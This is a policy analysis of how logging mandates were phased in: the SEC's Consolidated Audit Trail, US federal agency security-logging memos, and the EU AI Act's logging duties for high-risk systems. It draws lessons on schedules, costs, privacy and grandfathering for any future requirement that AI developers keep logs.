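Under the new system, brokers and exchanges report each time an order is received, routed, changed, cancelled or executed. Each firm attaches its own identifier to the order. The database operator then links these identifiers in a chain and gives the chain a single number, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains. Firms must also synchronise their clocks, because these events may be a fraction of a second apart.

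In their 2016 plan, the exchanges expected more than 58 billion records a day. The average in the first half of 2025 was about 562 billion, including 483 billion for options, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of the total were quotes from options market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, using computers that revise their prices whenever the market moves.

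### A schedule that depended on the builders

The 2012 rule required the exchanges and FINRA to design the system together, and the SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The plan staggered the start of reporting over two years.

| Group | Date in the 2016 plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and FINRA | 15 November 2017 | Partial reporting from 15 November 2018 |
| Larger brokers | 15 November 2018 | Stock orders from 22 June 2020, options from 20 July 2020 |
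| Small brokers | 15 November 2019 | Those already using OATS began stock reports in June 2020, the others in December 2021 |

The SEC refused the exchanges' request for an extra year, and the exchanges missed the deadline. When they began, they acknowledged that some required functions were missing. In February 2019 they replaced their contractor, Thesys Technologies, with a FINRA subsidiary and wrote off about $75 million of development work.

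In April 2020 the SEC replaced the brokers' reporting deadlines with five phases, largely following a timetable the exchanges had published. It delayed the first two phases by about two months because of the pandemic. Brokers reported ordinary stock orders first, then ordinary options orders. Manual orders, complex options trades and records of how a broker divided a trade among accounts came later, and customers' identities came last.

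This order made sense because brokers that used OATS already had staff and software for reporting orders, so they could start with the records they knew best. It also gave the database operator time to finish its work, and all the links needed for the first phase were running by 28 September 2020, according to the exchanges' progress report (CAT NMS Plan, 2021). FINRA kept OATS open until September 2021, when it was satisfied that the new data were reliable, so many brokers reported the same stock orders twice for more than 14 months. The overlap prevented a gap in regulators' records, but brokers had to pay for the double reporting even though they had not caused the delay.

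The SEC also gave the exchanges a financial reason to finish the audit trail. Its 2020 amendments required them to publish quarterly progress reports and meet four milestones. If they missed a milestone, they could recover less of their spending from brokers. This penalized the firms responsible for the delay, which a general extension would not have done. It's unclear how well the penalty worked. The exchanges met the 2020 reporting dates, but they had largely proposed those dates themselves. When the SEC approved a new funding system in March 2026, it left open whether they had met the final milestone.

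### How the system handled errors

The 2016 plan initially allowed errors in up to 5% of the records a firm submitted, with the limit to be lowered as firms gained experience. The SEC later made the builders' funding depend on this limit. The exchanges could claim full implementation only when every required function worked at the initial error rate or better. When they reported completion in July 2024, 14 years after the crash, they were in effect claiming to have met that standard.

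Accuracy also depended on when the operator linked the records. It originally produced provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after the trade and final links by 8 a.m. on the fifth day, which left time for corrections. When corrections came in very late, it rebuilt the affected order histories. According to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), a law firm's summary, the SEC stopped requiring the provisional links and most of the rebuilding. The operator now reprocesses late records once a quarter, and regulators can request provisional links.

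In November 2026 the SEC proposed dropping the numerical limits. Firms would instead have to correct their errors, follow written procedures for doing so and review those procedures every year, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. This would suit a mature system better than a new one. With a numerical limit, a regulator can be lenient with newcomers and then tighten the standard on a known date. Judging when written procedures are good enough is harder.

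### Forecast and actual cost

The SEC has compared its 2016 estimates with what the exchanges and FINRA spent on the central database. The table is in 2016 dollars.

| Cost | Forecast in 2016 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Building the database | $37.5 million to $65 million | $58.6 million, plus $72.8 million written off on the first contractor |
| Running it for a year | $36.5 million to $55 million | $126 million in 2021, $168 million in 2024, $143 million in 2025 |
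| Total for the first five years | $160 million to $539 million | $566 million |

The five-year cost was 11% above the top of the forecast, or 5% without the $32 million that the exchanges had agreed not to charge to brokers. Even the higher figure understates the overrun, because the five years began in 2019, before any broker was reporting. By 2024, the annual running cost was about three times the highest estimate.

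Running the working system has cost about fifteen times as much as building it. Cloud computing accounts for 66% to 75% of the running cost, since the operator has to process every day's records within hours and keep them for years. On the SEC's figures, and assuming 252 trading days a year, the price of handling a million records fell from about $2.50 in 2021 to about $1.75 in 2024, but the number of records nearly doubled, so the bill still rose by a third.

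The cost fell to about $1 per million records in 2025, partly because the SEC had started requiring less work. For example, the operator may now delete options quotes after a year. In March 2026 the SEC allowed it to delete everything older than three years, instead of the original six, and capped spending on future changes. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026), a copy of the SEC's press release, estimates savings of $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The exchanges' budget, in current dollars, fell from $248 million for 2025 to $156 million for 2026.

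These figures cover only the central database. Citadel Securities, a large market maker that opposes the funding arrangements, pointed out that in 2016 the SEC expected brokers to bear 90% of all costs through their own reporting systems, even if they paid nothing towards the database. Citadel thought the true share was higher. The SEC did not update its estimate when it compared the central costs, so the largest part of the forecast remains unchecked.

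### Who pays

The exchanges and FINRA first funded the system by lending money to the company they had set up to run it. A 2023 funding order let that company charge for each trade. The buyer's broker and the seller's broker each paid a third, and the exchange paid the rest, or FINRA did if the trade took place off an exchange.

Brokers objected that the exchanges could pass on their third of the costs through other fees. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the SEC's order. It ruled that the SEC had failed to justify letting the exchanges pass on their share and had left the database's actual costs out of its economic analysis, but it did not object to the three-way split. The company stopped billing at the end of 2025 and used its reserves. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar system with a new clause on passing on fees, and barred billing brokers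 after 31 March 2028. A brokers' trade association challenged that order in court eight days later.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) explains how the exchanges, FINRA and brokers split the audit trail's $401 million in costs from before 2022. The exchanges and FINRA must pay $83 million alone, including the system's costs for the year after they missed their first deadline and payments to the contractor they dropped. They also pay a third of the remainder, bringing their share to about 47% of the total. Brokers owe the other $212 million and had received bills for $173 million of it when the court's decision halted the charges. The company that the exchanges and FINRA set up began billing brokers for the last $39 million in June 2026, based on trades made from May.

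The fee depends on the number of shares traded, whereas the 2016 plan would have charged brokers by the number of messages they sent. The new method is simpler, but it gives market makers no reason to send fewer quotes, which make up most of the records. The SEC expects market makers to pay most of the brokers' share anyway, because they are on one side of so many trades.

### The retreat on customer data

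The original design would have stored investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers alongside their orders. Regulators wanted this so that they could follow one person's trading across several brokers. Brokers' associations and privacy advocates argued that thieves would target such a file and that it would itself invade investors' privacy. Investors have also sued, disputing the SEC's authority to order the system at all.

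The SEC gave way on collecting personal data in steps. In March 2020, before any broker had reported, it dropped social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for individuals in the US. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and allowed the operator to delete what it had already collected.

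The database still gives each customer an anonymous identifier, so regulators can see that one person traded through three brokers without knowing who it is. To get a name, they have to ask a broker, usually through the blue-sheet system that CAT might have largely replaced. The SEC made 5,109 such requests in 2024, which produced about 200,000 letters to brokers, and it expects the number to rise. The change made the database safer but returned some of the work to brokers. It directly saved $7 million to $9 million in the first year, which is small compared with the budget, so security and privacy were probably the main reasons for it.

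Customer details were the last phase, so the SEC had time to drop the most sensitive ones before anyone had sent them. It did not drop names and addresses then, so brokers built systems to report them, and the operator can now delete that data.

### What regulators use it for

FINRA uses the records to look for insider trading, manipulation and front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a customer's large order. It also uses them to decide which firms to examine, and says it now has to ask firms for less data. The SEC has cited the records in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA.

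This shows that the data are useful, but not how many cases regulators would have missed with the older systems. FINRA also has an interest, since its subsidiary runs the database. The exchanges have often complained about the cost, but Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that they told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback".

### The SEC's plan to take over

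On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the database itself, with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same records to the SEC or a contractor it chose. The SEC's reasons were mainly cost overruns and weak governance (Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)). Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)).

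The complaint about governance has some merit. When FINRA wrote its letter in June, the system had 28 owners with one vote each, and important decisions needed 19 votes. Four groups of related exchanges held 21 of the votes, so as few as two groups could block a decision. FINRA had one vote, though it oversees the more than 40% of stock trading that happens off the exchanges. The SEC specified much of what the system had to do but didn't pay for it. Under the proposal, the same agency would decide what to collect and have to ask for the money.

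Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027, and the brokers' fees end in March 2028. A delay of a few months, or a dispute in Congress over the budget, could leave the database short of money unless the SEC extends the fees.

### How far this applies to AI developers

Trading firms resemble frontier AI developers more closely than truckers or shipowners do. They use software to keep their logs, the largest firms are rich, and they compete on speed. They are also secretive, since a full record of a firm's orders could reveal its strategy. AI developers have similar worries about their methods.

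The audit trail was late because rival exchanges had to build a shared system together, not because the big brokers lacked money. Giving large firms like these more time to afford compliance therefore makes little sense. If a government wanted AI developers to send logs to a central store, it would do better to have the store working before setting the developers' first deadline, and to avoid making competitors build it jointly.

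Wealthy firms can also afford to fight in court. The 2025 ruling removed the funding but left the duty to report in place, partly because the two were in separate orders. A regulator that put a logging duty and its fees in one rule would risk losing both.

Regulators are also likely to underestimate the volume of data. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Logs of AI systems that act on their own could grow in the same way, because software produces the events without needing a person present. Rules on what to delete and when are easier to set at the start than after costs have risen.

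The anonymous customer identifier may be harder to copy for AI logs. A stock order has fixed fields, so an operator can remove the name and keep the price, time and quantity. People type names, medical details and business secrets into AI systems as ordinary text, and removing the account name would leave those details in the log. A central store for AI could avoid this by holding only the time, the system and the type of event, while developers kept the text and released it on request. Investigators would then wait longer for the content, as the SEC now does for investors' names.

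## Security logs in US government computer systems

A regulator can also give every organisation the same dates and raise the standard in steps. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) did this in August 2021, when it ordered US government agencies to keep better security logs of their computer systems. The steps ran from basic records to advanced ones over two years. When the two years ended, 17 of the 23 agencies that auditors examined had not reached the first step.

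### What a security log is for

Security event logs automatically record activity in a computer system. According to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026), they help security staff detect suspicious activity and investigate incidents. Each entry covers one event, such as a login, a change to a user's privileges or a connection between two machines. Under the 2021 rules, an entry had to include the time to the millisecond, the device, the network addresses at both ends and, where appropriate, the user's name and the command they ran.

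A single log entry is rarely enough to prove an attack. If an intruder logs in with a stolen password, gives the account administrator rights and copies a database, that leaves three entries, perhaps on three machines. To recognise them as one attack, an investigator needs all three, recorded by machines whose clocks match.

Agencies also have to keep log entries until investigators need them, and after the SolarWinds intrusion many entries were missing. SolarWinds sells network-management software that much of the US government used. Starting in September 2019, a foreign intruder broke into the company's network, used its software to get into federal agencies, and went unnoticed there for months. A January 2022 GAO review of the response found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. SC Media reported that one official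 told the auditors some agencies might no longer have had the evidence at all.

### Four levels and three dates

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules on logging. OMB's acting director, Shalanda Young, issued them on 27 August as memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021). The rules applied to all agencies at once but exempted national security systems. They set a scale for rating each agency's event logging (EL), from EL0 to EL3.

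| Level | Date | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | None | The agency fails at least part of the most important logging |
| EL1, basic | 27 August 2022 | Keep the most useful logs, protect them from tampering, collect them centrally within each part of the agency |
| EL2, intermediate | 27 February 2023 | Add less critical logs, publish the logs' structure, give the agency's top security team access to the more important ones |
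| EL3, advanced | 27 August 2023 | Add all remaining logs, detect unusual user behaviour automatically, give the top team access to everything |

From EL1 onwards, agencies also had to give logs to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies' networks, when either requested them.

Starting with the most useful logs was sensible, but it made the first step very large. The top category included logs of user accounts, email filters, network equipment, cloud services, and computers running Windows, Apple or Linux systems. Its list took up about 15 pages of the memo's appendix. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where staff can use them easily, and then for 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage.

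### What the auditors found

GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) reports that, as of August 2023, three of the 23 largest civilian agencies had reached EL3, none was at EL2, three were at EL1 and 17 were still at EL0.

The scoring made these results look worse than they were. An agency reached a level only if all its components met every requirement, and officials complained that this was "all or nothing". One said his agency had completed 98% of the EL1 requirements but was still at EL0. The published levels therefore did not show whether an agency was nearly finished or had barely started.

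Even so, most agencies were far from reaching EL3. Seven expected to reach it between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no date. Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of money or other resources, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had gaps in their technology or complications such as old systems, and eight were short of staff. One official estimated that his agency would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors.

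Another official said that his agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year, but would have to collect 70 terabytes a day to comply. That is ten times as much data, kept for up to two and a half times as long, so the agency's archive could have become 25 times as large. The actual increase was probably smaller, because OMB required agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours.

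Officials also told the auditors that two years was too short to secure funding for staff, licences and tools. The Labor Department's security chief said his agency had received no additional appropriations for the work, according to FedScoop's *Only 3 agencies have hit deadline for cyber event logging standards*.

The three successful agencies were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Agriculture had been merging its security operations centres under an earlier OMB order, and the Small Business Administration had begun to streamline its security services before the 2021 memo. Two of the three successes therefore owed much to a head start. The National Science Foundation credited a better licence and close work with the supplier of its log-analysis software. Size does not explain the results, because Agriculture is one of the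 larger departments and the small Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still at EL0.

GAO counted how many requirements agencies met but did not test whether agencies with better logs caught intruders sooner. Its audit is therefore good evidence of compliance but little evidence of how much security the government lost by missing the deadlines.

### The middle dates passed quietly

OMB should have seen from the first two deadlines that the last one was at risk. Agencies had 60 days from the memo to assess themselves and send OMB their plans and cost estimates, so OMB should have known about the funding gap by late October 2021. CISA held a workshop on the requirements in September 2021, but it did not publish guidance on which logs to prioritize until December 2022, four months after the EL1 deadline. OMB kept the remaining dates and set no penalty for missing any of them.

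In December 2023, GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully meet the logging requirements. GAO's records show that all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026. A recommendation stays open until the agency supplies enough evidence that it has complied, so some agencies may have come close. In 2024, CISA and Microsoft gave all agencies a more advanced logging feature for free, Federal News Network reported, but agencies still had to pay for storing the logs and for people to read them.

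### The 2026 replacement

OMB dropped M-21-31 on 22 May 2026. In the replacement, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), OMB director Russell Vought wrote that the old memo had improved agencies' basic abilities, but that keeping huge amounts of data without a clear use had "proved neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Agencies must now give priority to logs that help them spot attacks as they happen and investigate them afterwards. They must keep logs for one year, down from two and a half.

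The three agencies that met the old standard on time had paid for storage that OMB no longer requires. As with the extensions for medicines, those that had waited benefited more from the change.

The new deadlines run from the day CISA published its guide to the requirements. CISA published it on 20 August (Edwards, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*, 2026), the last day OMB had allowed. Agencies had 90 days to submit a plan, and 120, 180 and 320 days from publication to reach the first three levels. The table shows the resulting dates and some of the thresholds for each system. A system's assets are the devices and software that belong to it.

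| Level | Date | Assets in a central inventory | Inventoried assets with usable logs | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | 6 months |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | 12 months |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | 12 months, 3 of them searchable |
| 4 | None | 95% | 95% | 12 months, 6 of them searchable |

This design corrects several faults of the old one. The first step is much smaller. Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so the agency that was 98% finished would now be reported as nearly done. Because the deadlines are tied to the guide, a late guide would have moved them all automatically, whereas in 2021 the deadlines started running before agencies had detailed help. When CISA updates the guide, agencies get 60 days to return to level 2 and 120 days to return to level 3, so the standard can rise without a new memo.

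Vought did not specify what share of an agency's systems must reach a level for the agency to meet the deadline. If all of them must, the old "all or nothing" test still applies to deadlines. It certainly still applies within a system, because the weakest element sets the system's overall level. The retention rules also don't quite fit together. The memo's minimum baseline is six months of searchable logs, but only level 4 requires that, and level 4 has no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still fall short of the baseline.

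OMB cancelled the old rules three months before the new guide existed and six months before agencies' plans were due. Nick Leiserson, a think-tank policy expert who worked on cybersecurity in the Biden White House, said in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging in the meantime. OMB could have avoided the gap by keeping the old EL1 requirements in force until the first new deadline.

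The agencies' plans were due on 18 November 2026. OMB and CISA do not appear to have published how many arrived. The first test of actual logging is on 18 December.

### Checks and money

The 2023 audit covers another requirement that offers a rough comparison for judging what the logging schedule lacked. OMB told agencies to put endpoint detection, software that watches computers and phones for signs of attack, on at least 80% of their equipment by the end of September 2023. Its measure of compliance gave credit for partial progress, and by August, 16 of the 23 agencies reported that they had met the target. Congress had given CISA $650 million in 2021, and CISA set aside $257 million of it to help agencies with this software and a related monitoring programme. CISA also planned to check coverage through monitoring tools on the agencies' own networks.

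The logging rules had none of these at the start. Logging is also harder, which explains some of the difference. An agency can buy endpoint software from one supplier, while logs come from almost every machine it owns. But the money and the checks probably mattered too, because a lack of funding was among the most common reasons agencies gave for missing the logging deadlines.

The new schedule has some financial support, because CISA offers civilian agencies a free shared platform for storing and searching logs. FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*, an article by an executive at the log-software company Elastic, recommends the platform as a way to meet the new rules, but acknowledges that each agency must still find its devices, extract the logs and employ analysts. The 320 days allowed is less than half the time that agencies had told GAO was too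 short to obtain funding.

The checks look weaker. Agencies will again report their own levels, and CISA, which has to advise them, is rebuilding after staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). GAO says it will update its findings once it confirms what agencies have done under the new memo, but in 2023 it published its results after the last deadline had passed.

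The percentages also depend on complete inventories, which many agencies don't have. OMB required agencies to list their connected equipment, such as sensors and industrial controllers, by September 2024. Only three of 22 agencies had done so that December, and 15 had by September 2026, according to Executive Gov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance*. The housing department found more than 160 such devices that its old system had missed. Because the logging measure counts only assets on the list, an agency that overlooks a device can report better coverage than one that finds it. An outside check therefore has to start with the inventory.

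CISA's guide covers the quality of logs, which the percentages do not measure. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the guide's warning that a connected log source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrive late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. The guide includes checklists for testing this. A regulator that counted only connected devices would miss these failures, much as inspectors who read a well-falsified driving log saw nothing wrong.

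The clear advantage of staging by quality rather than by firm is that everyone starts keeping some records at the first date. This approach may also suit private firms better than agencies, since firms can raise money without waiting for Congress and a regulator can fine them. The first step would have to be small enough to finish, and an outsider would have to test the logs at the first date, while there was still time to change the later dates.

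## Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Whether an AI system must keep logs under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for. Companies that sell software for ranking job applicants will have to build automatic logging into it, but those that sell chatbots for planning holidays will not. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, moved them to December 2027.

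### Which systems must keep logs

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are on a list of sensitive uses, which Legal 500 summarises as recruitment and managing workers, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Others are safety components of products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or are such products themselves. In either case, the AI is high-risk only if the product needs an independent safety assessment.

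A company can treat a system on the list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The company must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. Leaving the final decision to a person may not be enough to avoid high-risk status. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test under the European Commission's draft guidance is how much the system influences the decision. A system whose rankings recruiters nearly always follow would therefore probably be high-risk.

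Developers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but the logging rules do not cover the models themselves. A frontier developer has to build in logs only if it sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring assistant that runs on its model.

### What the logs must contain

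The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help the provider monitor the system after sale and help the deployer monitor it in use. They must also help identify when the system may put people at risk or has changed substantially.

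Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. For every other system, the provider must work out what to record. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* recommends starting from the risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

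The table shows what one log entry might contain if an employer used a tool to rank applicants for a warehouse planner job. The fields are only examples, because the Act prescribes none for hiring.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Puts events in order |
| Version | Software 4.1, ranking model of 2 March | Shows whether the system has changed |
| Task | Warehouse planner, criteria set 3 | Shows whether the use fits the intended purpose |
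| Applicant | Reference number | Lets the employer trace a complaint without logging a name |
| Input | Link to the stored CV; warning that employment dates were unreadable | Shows what the model had to work with |
| Output | 41 out of 100, ranked 212th of 260 | Shows the result |
| Human check | None before the rejection email | Shows whether oversight worked |

If the applicant complains in July, the employer can see that the software misread the CV and that nobody checked the result. The employer can also search for other entries with the same warning. If 30 of the 260 applicants had one, the fault probably lay in the software and not in one badly formatted CV. The entry does not show why the model gave a score of 41, and it can reveal discrimination only if somebody matches the reference numbers with data on applicants' sex or ethnicity.

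Six months is short for this purpose. An applicant who learns in October that the employer used AI may find that the log entry from March is gone. The EU's AI Office, which supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, has five years to act on a breach. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies to consider this five-year limit when deciding how long to keep logs.

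An employer that uses the tool through a website may hold few logs, because most are on the provider's servers. The provider may in turn depend on another company's model. If so, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the model's supplier will give. The 2026 law added fines for breaking this rule. As with medicines, one firm's records can depend on another's, though usually only two or three firms are involved.

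### The original dates and the new ones

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. The table gives the main dates before and after the 2026 law.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
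| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses, including logs | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, including logs | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

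The EU phased in the duties by type of AI, starting with the practices it considered most harmful. Small firms get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines but must comply by the same dates as large ones.

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products, and it applies to all the high-risk duties, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and logging. Some of the supervisory system started on time, including the EU database and the procedures for checking systems on the market. Supervisors can therefore prepare before the firms' duties begin, whereas the stock exchanges were still building the audit trail when brokers' first deadline passed.

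Lawmakers were much stricter about labelling AI-generated content. Providers of generative AI have had to mark its output in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. The Commission wanted a six-month transition period for systems already on the market, but lawmakers cut it to four months, ending on 2 December 2026. Marking is a narrower task than full compliance with the high-risk rules, but the short transition shows that the EU was willing to order a quick retrofit of software already in use.

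### Late standards and late authorities

In recital 40 of the 2026 law's introductory text, lawmakers concluded that delays to standards, guidance and national authorities threatened the effective start of the high-risk duties and could raise firms' costs too much to justify keeping the original date.

The logging standard was late. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) should have released its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for formal comment by 12 February 2025. It did so on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging deadline. If publication slips by another 15 months, it will miss both deadlines.

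Firms that follow the standard will have a presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The draft also relies on unfinished standards for risk management and quality management, and on an international standard for AI logging. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Neither was final in June 2026. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

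The draft would fill some of the gaps in the Act. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough of a system's behaviour from its logs to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is why the version and task matter in the hiring example. An "event" can also be something that should have happened but did not, such as a missing human check. If a potential harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs long enough to identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

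One of the main purposes of the logs is to help providers monitor AI systems after sale, but the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for this monitoring. Providers of listed systems may therefore have only three months to check that their logs supply the information the template requires. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit some of the Act's duties, including logging. Until it decides, makers of regulated products cannot be sure how much of the logging duty will apply to them.

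There is less evidence on national authorities. Germany has named the Federal Network Agency as its main supervisor, with the financial regulator responsible for AI in regulated financial services. But in October 2026 a data privacy consultant told a conference that member states were still setting up their authorities, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed*, 2026).

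### A start date tied to readiness

The European Commission first wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and guidance. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, the duties would have applied to the listed uses six months after the Commission decided that enough support was available, and to products twelve months after that decision. If the decision was late or never came, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

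Lawmakers eventually fixed these dates, which were the latest in the Commission's plan, and dropped the possibility of an earlier start. For logging, this may have made little difference. If the Commission had issued its decision on the day CEN plans to publish the standard, the duties would have started on 30 November 2027, two days before the fixed date. However, the Commission could have decided sooner that its own guidelines were enough.

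In the final law, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have the supporting material ready on time to provide legal certainty and avoid further delays. The same reasons probably explain the fixed dates. A company can plan a budget and a product release around 2 December 2027, but under the Commission's plan it might have had only six months' notice. The Commission would also have faced lobbying over whether the support was good enough. The US government's new security-log deadlines run from the publication of a guide, but a single agency writes that guide and had a date for finishing it. The EU needs several AI standards to be ready together, and committees with members from many countries write them.

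Fixed dates are a problem if the standards are late again, because only another law can move them. The 2026 law took just over eight months from proposal to taking effect. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a change by about the end of March 2027 for it to take effect before December. That is two months before the logging standard is due to be published, so the Commission would have to guess whether the standard would be on time. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, although firms that ignored similar advice about medicine tracing benefited.

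### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts providers and deployers from the high-risk duties, including logging, for high-risk systems that are on the market before those duties start to apply. The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly. Recital 39 applies the exemption to each type and model of system, so once a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit, it can keep selling identical ones after the deadline.

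This exemption goes further than the one for old trucks, which covers only vehicles that already exist. A provider that sells a hiring tool to one customer on 1 December 2027 could sell the same version to thousands of employers in 2030, and none of them would have to keep logs under the Act. A competitor that launched a similar tool a day later would have to comply in full. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final compliance deadline, 2 August 2030. The rule for older general-purpose models is stricter, because their providers get two extra years and then have to comply even if the models have not changed.

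How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. In the original Act, this is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". That is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition does not fit exempt systems well, because they may never have had an initial assessment under the Act.

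Fixing a display error would not end the exemption, but adding a feature that scores video interviews probably would. Replacing the model inside a hiring tool is harder to classify, because the screen and the purpose may stay the same while the rankings change for thousands of applicants. The provider could call this routine maintenance, but a regulator could reasonably call it a new design. Small updates raise a similar problem if none is significant alone but together they transform the product.

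Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long. A tool that relies on another company's model may have to switch models when the supplier withdraws the old one. The exemption is likely to last longest for older software that rarely changes, such as a fixed credit-scoring formula. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off improvements or describe them as minor, including improvements that would make a system safer or fairer.

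Supervisors will find it hard to check whether a substantial modification has ended a system's exemption. One purpose of the logs is to identify such modifications, but an exempt system does not have to keep any, so supervisors would have to rely on release notes, contracts and customers' memories. An inexpensive remedy would be to require providers that claim the exemption to register the exempt version and keep a dated list of changes.

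### The case for the delay and the case against it

Banks were among the firms that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The Commission received 718 responses to its first consultations on simplifying digital rules and 513 to a later call for evidence, and found broad support for making some of the rules easier to apply. It estimated that its proposals would save €297 million to €433 million. That estimate covers the whole package, so it does not show what the delay alone would save.

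The best argument for waiting is that some high-risk systems need a certificate from an approved independent body before a company can sell them, and governments were late in approving those bodies. A firm deadline could have kept a safe medical device off the market because nobody was available to assess it. Canada had a similar problem when its deadline for truck recorders approached and no certified device was on sale. Firms that built their systems before the standards existed might also have had to redo some of the work.

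These arguments are weaker for logging. A provider can record times, versions, inputs and outputs without an approved assessor, and changing the format of a software log later usually costs much less than replacing a device in a truck. The Act also does not require firms to exchange logs in a common format, so a provider's early records are unlikely to become useless.

Digital rights groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's plans, saying they would weaken existing protections. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly, and asked lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible.

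The strongest argument against the delay is that some of its effects could be permanent. Moving the start date moved the cut-off for grandfathering. Under the old schedule, a hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. It is now exempt until its design changes significantly. People rejected by such tools may have no record to support a complaint, and regulators will have less evidence about which systems cause harm when the duties begin.

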